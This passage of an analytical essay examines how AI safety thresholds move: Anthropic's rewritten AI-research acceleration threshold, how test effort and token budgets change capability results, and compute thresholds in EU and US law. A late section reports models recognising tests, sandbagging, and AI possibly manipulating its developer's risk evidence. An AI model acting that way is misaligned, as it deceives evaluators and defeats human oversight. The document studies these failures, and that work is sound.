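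Nobody can tell how far the threshold moved. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 went through both the task tests and a survey. Both passed the suite 2 cutoff, but the surveyed staff judged that neither met the threshold, so the results show only that the survey's effective threshold is somewhere above Opus 4.6. The surveys are also hard to compare with each other. The second question allowed for three months of improvements, which should have produced more yes answers. It also went to fewer heavy users, who might have been more impressed by the model or more aware of its faults.

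Anthropic could have measured the overlap better by asking the same employees the same questions about both models, ideally without telling them which model they were using. It did ask staff to compare upgrades, and nobody rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the one before it. Their answers give some idea of how fast the models are improving, but not of how far they still are from the threshold.

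Even a well-designed survey would be hard to repeat, because employees get used to better models and may become harder to impress. The job in the definition can also change. If AI takes over the routine parts of an entry-level researcher's work, the company will hire people for the rest, and a model will have to be more capable to replace them. Anthropic had guarded against a similar problem in its threshold for basic help with weapons by using the online resources available in 2023 as the baseline, but it set no such date for the researcher threshold.

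A biological test in the same system cards shows how much easier it is to assess a change of cutoff when the scale stays the same. Experts used a model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. For Opus 4.5, an average below 4.5 would have been a warning sign. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered this to 1.8, so a model had to be more helpful to cause concern. The averages were 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, so neither model would have crossed either cutoff. (The comparison between models is rougher, because the first group had four days and the second had three.)

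The shift in the researcher threshold had little practical effect for Opus 4.6. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place, and on 10 February 2026 it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, written to the standard the threshold would have required. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised such reports for all later frontier models that clearly exceeded that one. Anthropic explained that ruling out the threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

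The promise did not cover Opus 4.5 itself. Anthropic released that model after a preliminary check of its behaviour and without a full affirmative case, though it strongly believed it could have made one. If Anthropic had still used the task suites to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, it would have had to write that case.

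## Anthropic's doubling threshold: the definition itself is rewritten

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, which it had ended up judging mainly by a staff survey. The new threshold requires, roughly, that AI double the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic changed its wording in April and again in July, and announced in November that it had met the threshold. These were open decisions rather than threshold drift. But Anthropic also needed a new way of measuring, and by the summer its estimates were very close to the threshold.

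### Three wordings in five months

In March 2025, Anthropic created the entry-level researcher threshold and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only a form of the higher one. That threshold covers AI that could completely take over or "dramatically accelerate" the work of leading research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic checks for this only in AI research.

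That general description has stayed the same, but Anthropic has changed its explanation of when it will consider the threshold met. In February, the test was whether a model could bring about as much AI progress in one year as two years had brought between 2018 and 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, sets out two ways to reach the threshold. The first is a set of models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the doubling, and that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration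 if it continues.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, adds a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended run (at least three model generations) that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. The company also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead". Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change this threshold, and on 2 December Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version.

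| | 3.0 (24 February) | 3.1 (2 April) | 3.4 (8 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to double | progress or researchers' productivity (unclear) | progress in aggregate capabilities | progress in aggregate capabilities |
| Compared with | 2018–2024 | the rate expected without AI | the rate expected without AI, and the fastest extended rate before AI mattered |
| Evidence | what a model could do | progress observed or expected | progress observed or expected |
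| Further acceleration | not mentioned | "could" follow | "seems likely" to follow |

### How Anthropic described the changes

Anthropic said on its website that the April edits were "minor" and did not "significantly change the substance of the policy". Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean a doubling of either progress or researchers' productivity, and the company specified that it meant progress. In the policy's changelog, it also called the edits mostly clarifications, but added that the edit to this threshold "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

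The changelog is the more accurate of the two. The revision replaces a historical baseline with a hypothetical one and allows the company to act on progress that it merely expects. Both changes go beyond a clarification, such as choosing between two readings of a sentence. The web page does link to a marked-up copy that shows every edit, so the company did not hide the changes.

Anthropic explained the July change more fully. People had asked what would happen if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate stayed constant or fell. Under the April wording, this could count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic decided it should not, because other factors would be slowing progress about as much as AI was speeding it up, and progress would most likely continue much as before. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive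 self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What "double the rate" means

The April and July versions share a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together increase effective scale 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year, not 18-fold (9 × 2).

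Growth of this kind multiplies, so the way to compare speeds is with logarithms. If G is a year's growth and 9 is the normal figure, the speed-up s is

s = log G ÷ log 9

The value of s is exactly 2 for 81-fold growth but only 1.3 for 18-fold growth, so a company that made the mistake would announce a doubling when progress was about a third faster than normal.

A doubling of progress also requires much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps, and they work with the policy's own numbers. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold to bring the total to 81. That is three normal years of work on algorithms in one. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which labour and computing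 power matter equally:

speed of research ∝ √(labour × computing power)

A company would need 9 times as much labour to triple the speed with the same computing power. Cotra puts the requirement at 4 to 9 times when the acceleration begins and perhaps 10 after some months, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She considers these figures very uncertain, though they are not far from the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

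The April choice between the two readings therefore mattered a great deal. In a note published on 8 July, the day version 3.4 took effect, METR researcher Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled the researchers' total output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. If he is right, Anthropic had passed the threshold on the productivity reading by the second quarter of 2026, but a doubling of output falls far short of the threshold on the progress reading.

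### The same facts under each wording

An imaginary company that tracks its yearly progress in points on an index of AI capabilities can show how far the wordings differ. From 2018 to 2024 it gained an average of 8 points a year, and in its best extended run before AI tools mattered, it gained 10 a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so without AI it would now gain 5 points a year. AI makes its researchers four times as productive, which brings the yearly gain back up to 10.

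| Wording | Needed for the threshold | Actual figure | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, read as productivity | 2 times normal output per researcher | 4 times | yes |
| 3.0, read as overall progress | 16 points a year | 10 | no |
| 3.1 | 10 points a year | 10 | yes |
| 3.4 | 20 points a year | 10 | no |

(For version 3.1, assume that further acceleration is at least possible.)

Anthropic had this kind of steady company in mind in July. AI is helping the company's research a great deal, but an outsider looking only at its products would see nothing unusual.

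The difference between the April and July wordings always runs in the same direction. Write r for the current rate of progress, r₀ for the rate expected without AI, and r_F for the fastest extended rate before AI mattered. Version 3.1 requires

r ≥ 2r₀

and version 3.4 requires

r ≥ 2 × (the larger of r₀ and r_F)

Any company that passes the second test also passes the first, but not the other way round. The July revision could therefore only make the acceleration route harder to satisfy or leave it unchanged. The revision makes no difference if progress without AI would have been at least as fast as the best earlier run, for instance because the company is buying computing power faster than ever. If progress without AI would have been slower than that run, the revision makes the route harder to satisfy.

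### Which years count as normal

AI progress had already sped up before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best score grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The change came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

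Suppose the earlier pace held from 2018 and was one unit a year, so the later pace was 1.9. The average for 2018 to 2024 is then about 1.1, and double that is 2.2. A developer that kept up its late-2024 pace of 1.9 would be most of the way to the February threshold without any help from AI. Under the July wording, it would have to reach 3.8, double its fastest extended rate. The July threshold is therefore more than 70 per cent higher, although both versions say "double".

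The February baseline, 2018–2024, would also have been hard to calculate, because Epoch AI's index data goes back only to March 2022 and leaves out more than four of the seven years. The size of the 2024 speed-up also depends on the measure. On METR's time horizon, it was 40 per cent and came in October. Dropping this baseline is probably the easiest of the changes to defend.

The April baseline has a different weakness. Anthropic can't observe how fast its research would go without AI, so it has to estimate that rate. The fastest extended rate actually occurred, but the company still has to decide when AI's contribution became "significant". By November 2025, Anthropic's staff were already reporting large productivity gains from AI. If a baseline includes months when AI was already helping, it is too high, and the measured acceleration is too low.

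### The measurements from August to November

Anthropic's first published assessment under the July wording was its August 2026 risk report, which also set out the updated threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with METR's account of a private version. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

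Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of the leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of research to within 1.5 per cent. The public sentence was much more definite than the evidence behind it.

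In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

On the same day, METR published its own measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

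The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| METR's analysis of the index | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

With the policy's illustrative 9-fold baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would mean 65-fold growth in a year. The ends of the interval would mean 27-fold and about 470-fold growth, a much wider range than the speed-up figures suggest. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true speed-up is above 2. That probability does not account for the choice of analysis, which changes the estimate even more than the statistical uncertainty does.

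METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even if 1.4 is the better estimate, it falls well short of a doubling.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in a later card for a smaller model. Adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the internal models.

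Outsiders also cannot check most of what persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public case for "about twice" weaker than the case METR saw.

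Under the policy, it must also be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause of the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, which is more than enough to meet that test. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

This condition mattered in an earlier case. The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, implies progress at more than four times the usual pace. But Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so by that account the jump did not count, regardless of its speed. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

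### The announcement of 10 November

Anthropic disclosed its position on the threshold in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026) describes how this disclosure first changed. In the 26 October version, Anthropic made no claim about being near the threshold. On 2 November, it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened, and that it might rewrite the policy.

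On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic amended the filing again. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new text, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold based on its "overall rate of progress" and what it expected of future models, rather than what it observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

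Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The April revision made this possible. The February threshold depended on what "a model" could do, so Anthropic could have waited until it had a model that met it. Since April, an expected doubling has been enough. That is sensible for a threshold based on speed, because it takes months of results to establish a rate of progress, and a company that waits for them will learn of an acceleration only after much of it has happened.

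But Anthropic did not carry the change through to the rest of the policy, where the consequences still depend on individual models. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. Any risk report that covers the model and leaves out important information must then have an outside review. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until the company could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

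So Anthropic has crossed the threshold without saying that any existing model is highly capable. It may be on the way to building one, which could be enough for the promise about delays to apply. But the policy does not explain how to infer from a company's expected pace whether a particular model is highly capable.

### Closer to the danger, or further from the line?

One explanation for the revisions is that Anthropic was learning how to describe the danger it had in mind. The other is that a company with a lot to lose adjusted a safety threshold as it approached it. These are the main dates for 2026:

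| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 introduces the threshold |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 specifies aggregate capabilities |
| Early June | Anthropic files confidentially to go public |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 adds the second baseline |
| 15 July | Date of the models in METR's review of the August report |
| August | Risk report: "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Filing: "may imminently meet" the threshold |
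| 5 November | METR's two reports |
| 10 November | Filing: threshold met |

The April revision fits the innocent explanation well. Staff surveyed in February had typically reported that AI doubled their productivity. If Anthropic had meant productivity, it would have had to consider the threshold met, or nearly met, from the start, and there is no sign that it ever did. The April version also made the threshold easier to reach in one respect, by letting the company act on expected progress. A company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to add that wording, and Anthropic used exactly this wording in November.

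The July wording is harder to judge. Anthropic's reasoning about steady progress is sound if runaway acceleration is the only concern. But the general description still covers AI that can "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, and the imaginary company with its constant 10 points a year seems to fit it. In the same row of the policy, Anthropic also warns that AI systems at this level might do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and might manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, so it remains even when good ideas have become scarcer. The threshold can also be met if AI fully replaces the research staff, but that covers the danger only in the extreme case. The July wording therefore tracks runaway acceleration more closely, but is less sensitive to the risk that AI compromises the company's assessments.

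The timing also looks bad. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) dates the confidential filing to early June, about a month before the revision. The models that METR thinks may already have crossed the threshold are dated one week after the revision. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust, so no outside body has to agree. Both edits to the conditions for acceleration, the extra baseline and the change from "could" to "seems likely", made those conditions harder to meet.

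Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold under the stricter wording counts against the suspicion. It came four months after Anthropic adopted that wording, in a document for investors. Anthropic had just reserved the right to rewrite the policy, and by 2 December it had not used that right. The announcement was not entirely voluntary, though. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's reports before publication, so it presumably knew what they contained. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, wrote on 6 November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

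It isn't clear which answer would have suited Anthropic. Admitting that it had crossed a safety threshold could attract regulators, but claiming that its AI was doubling the pace of research could also attract investors. Ghosts in the Machine cites a warning from the news site TechCrunch that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing. If Anthropic's financial interest could explain either answer, it is weak evidence of the motive for a particular edit.

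The effect of the July edit is easier to assess than the motive. If the indicator of 1.97 compared Anthropic's summer pace with its best extended run before AI mattered, the company was just short of a doubling under the July wording. It would have reached one under the April wording if its progress without AI had been only 1.5 per cent slower than in that earlier run.

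## One model, different test effort: how elicitation moves a capability result

Anthropic changed its threshold by rewriting it, but a test result can change even when the wording, the tasks and the model stay the same. The result also depends on elicitation, which is the effort and technique testers put into the test. A model may fail a hacking task if testers stop it after an hour, but solve it if they give it a day.

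### What testers can vary

The simplest thing to change is the number of attempts. If a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which passes 50 per cent at 14 attempts. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

The way successes are counted can still decide a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the security company Irregular, which ran Astra on ten long hacking exercises. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. If the cutoff were 80 per cent, Astra would reach it by the first measure but not by the second. The right measure depends on the threat, because a criminal who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while someone whose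 first failure sets off an alarm needs a reliable model.

Testers also cap the number of tokens a model can process while it works. A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word. A model can use its tokens on one long attempt, which gives it room to explore and fix mistakes, or on several short ones.

Tools also affect the result. For example, a program that condenses the record of a long attempt helps a model keep track of what it has already tried. GPT-4o's time horizon fell by about a third when METR changed only its testing software. Testers can also reword the instructions or train the model further on similar tasks.

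Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, limited this effort in one of its definitions, which counted what a model could do after extra work costing less than 1 per cent as much as its training. But when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its testers had sometimes left out basic methods, including best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much, and began to track such gaps.

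In the same review, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush elicitation. This may have improved the tests, but it also gave models twice as long to pass a threshold unnoticed.

### The same models at several token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the effect of the token budget in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a selection of its private hacking tasks. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not by any model at 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released in November 2025 gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

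In a broader study, *More compute, more capability*, AISI then raised the budget step by step on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and health care. For hacking, it calculated time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate.

| What AISI measured | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | about 4 hours (50 million) |
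| Time horizon of the best models | about 2 hours (2.5 million) | about 14 hours (50 million) |
| Simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours | no model finished (under 30 million) | finished (30 million or more) |

With 20 times the tokens, the horizons grew six- or sevenfold. METR's new set of tasks changed individual models' horizons by at most 57 per cent. The two measures differ in their tasks and success rates, but the gap is so large that the token budget probably deserves at least as much attention as the choice of tasks.

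A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI estimates that an agent (a model that works on its own) needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the hardest tasks, which are usually the ones that matter for a safety threshold.

The token budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

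More tokens help on some tests but not others. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on public software tests by about 25 per cent, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. If so, thresholds for hacking are more sensitive to the budget than thresholds for giving advice. AISI could not say how much of the gain in its study with Irregular came from the supporting software rather than the models.

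### A cutoff missed at 10 million tokens and passed at 20 million

AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. The budgets in between are easy to work out if every doubling adds the same amount. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes 4.64 doublings, and 25 points divided by 4.64 is about 5.4 points each. With a budget of B million tokens, the success rate in per cent is therefore

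S(B) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2)

Suppose a policy calls for extra precautions once a model solves 20 per cent of the tasks. The table adds an imaginary older model that starts at the same 5 per cent but gains only half as much from each doubling.

| Budget (million tokens) | Newer model | Older model | Newer model needs precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | no |
| 5 | 12.1% | 8.6% | no |
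| 10 | 17.5% | 11.3% | no |
| 20 | 22.9% | 13.9% | yes |
| 50 | 30.0% | 17.5% | yes |

The newer model reaches the cutoff at about 14 million tokens, so a tester who stops at 10 million would clear the model, but one who continues to 20 million would not.

At 2 million tokens the two models have the same score, so lowering the cutoff enough to flag the newer one would also flag the older one, which stays below 20 per cent even at 50 million tokens.

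Cost doesn't justify a small token budget in this case. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which almost any attacker could afford. At that average, ten attempts at each of the 78 hacking tasks in one of AISI's analyses would cost the tester around $7,800.

### Why a result is a lower bound

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task might solve it with better tools, more time or more effort from the testers.

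The effect on a threshold follows from this. Let f(a, e) be the score of a model with ability a when testers put in effort e, and suppose that the score rises with both. For a cutoff c, the effective threshold is the ability a_e for which

f(a_e, e) = c

If e goes up and c stays the same, a_e has to come down. In terms of rates of change,

da_e/de = −(∂f/∂e) ÷ (∂f/∂a)

which is negative because both terms on the right are positive. Better testing makes a policy stricter and weaker testing makes it more lenient, so a company in a hurry could loosen its own threshold just by testing less thoroughly.

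Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says other people may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the company puts into assessing risk, and calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google does not expect anyone to put in much more effort than it does.

Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. It reserves the right to adjust them if rapid progress has made its safety margin too small. It can also reset an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. These adjustments could correct for a change in elicitation, but they could also hide one.

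A score can also be too high. Astra got 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model passes by using the ability the test is supposed to measure.

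### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers should therefore use the model's highest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, and the "best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, testers should also train the model further, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

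The framework has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (those with extra protection against attack) without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. An internal group weighs all the evidence, rather than relying on a single score, and advises the company's leadership.

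On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The wording of the threshold did not change between the two announcements.

The decision rested partly on very long runs. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard research tools, and supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. It took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that the browser copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to that release. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened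 operating system within 12 hours.

The browser test would have counted as a failure if it had been limited to 24 hours. In Irregular's tests, which gave Astra no public internet access, Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The targets may have differed as much as the effort did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort. But the threshold concerns hardened systems, and Irregular's results alone would have made a much weaker case for Critical.

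Most of the change between GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and Astra probably came from the model rather than from harder testing. Irregular gave both models the same 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 to Sol's 34. On an OpenAI test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. But OpenAI reports no matching run for Sol, so nobody outside the company can tell what Sol would have done with 41 hours and 64 subagents.

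OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company acted before the final verdict on Astra. Once Critical was a possibility, it applied its strictest security rules to work on the model and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. Many jobs were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new rules. Acting on a "cannot rule out" finding makes sense if test results are lower bounds, since a model that scores just under a threshold may well be over it.

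### Counting refusals

Elicitation can also fail because a model refuses to answer. For each of its four tests for the High level in biology, OpenAI reports Astra's plain score and a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Cutoff | Plain score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
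| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The choice matters only for the third test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra's plain score is equivalent to 38 correct answers and its adjusted score to 54, because the adjusted score counts 16 refusals as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions. Under that rule, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or about 86 per cent, which is also above the cutoff.

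Refusing more than a quarter of the questions is well above the "negligible rate" that OpenAI's framework requires. Counting refusals as successes compensates by erring on the side of caution, but it also means that a model can cross a cutoff by refusing more often. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training, which made the model refuse more.

OpenAI could avoid the problem by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, as it did for its Critical-level biology tests. That version scored 0.35 on a protein test where the ordinary model scored 0.40, and 0.45 on a virus test where the ordinary model scored 0.42. Both versions scored well below the cutoffs of 0.60 for the protein test and 0.75 for the virus test.

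### Full effort or comparable results

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation and consistent testing across models among the things that make an assessment valid. These goals are in tension because the best way to draw out a new model's capabilities is often one that nobody used on the old model.

To keep its regular tracking of time horizons consistent, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens and simple supporting software. It concedes that both make models look less capable than they are. Without the limit, the best models would pass so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The low limit lets AISI keep comparing models, but it also makes the scores a bad basis for deciding that a model is safe.

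OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires testers to use the best scaffolds "presently" available, so the procedure changes every time someone writes a better one, and the effective threshold keeps falling while its definition stays the same. This is easy to defend, because attackers get the better software too. But it means that a finding that a model is below a threshold goes out of date even though the model has not changed.

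### Models that recognise a test

Raising the budget helps only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model responding to a test significantly differently than it performs in real conditions. A model can do this deliberately only if it suspects it is being tested, and recent models often suspect this. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, despite precautions.

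Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran Astra through six simulated situations and read its written reasoning. At the lower of the two reasoning settings Apollo reported, Astra mentioned that it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, against 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6 per cent. More reasoning may help the model recognise a test, or it may just give the model more chances to mention one. Either way, the setting that should bring out the most ability also produces the most mentions of being tested.

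More realistic tests produce fewer signs that a model is aware of being tested. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of them, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also had 53 per cent fewer serious violations than Sol. Excluding every task in which either model seemed aware of a test changed that figure only to about 57 per cent, so the comparison between the two models held in this case. These counts may miss some awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

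When a model recognises that its behaviour is being tested, both good and bad results are less reliable. It may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it thinks the situation isn't real. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests whose answers it saw in training. Apollo, which had only three days for its evaluation, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

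A model that guesses it is in a test can score below its true ability, but not above it. Astra could not have broken into a browser just by guessing that it was in a test, so its successes still count. A failure is weaker evidence because the model may have held back, and companies rely on failures when they argue that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without it. An upper bound is much harder to justify than a lower one, because testers have to estimate how much ability a model has not shown them.

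## Computing-power thresholds in law: a fixed number of operations

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written some AI thresholds as a number of operations, because a developer can count the calculations used to train a model, while a tester can never be sure of having seen everything it can do. Such a number resembles the physical reference that other AI thresholds lack, but somebody still has to decide which calculations to count, and the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year.

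### The legal lines

Training a model means adjusting its weights, also called parameters, a little at a time over a huge amount of data. Nearly all this work is multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with fractional parts is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

| Law | Computing-power threshold | In force |
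|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | yes, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025 bill) | more than 10²⁶ operations, plus a minimum cost | from 1 January 2027 |

The New York row describes the bill as it stood in 2025. That year, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted the New York bill's dollar threshold with California's reliance on computing power alone.

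Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

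A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train.

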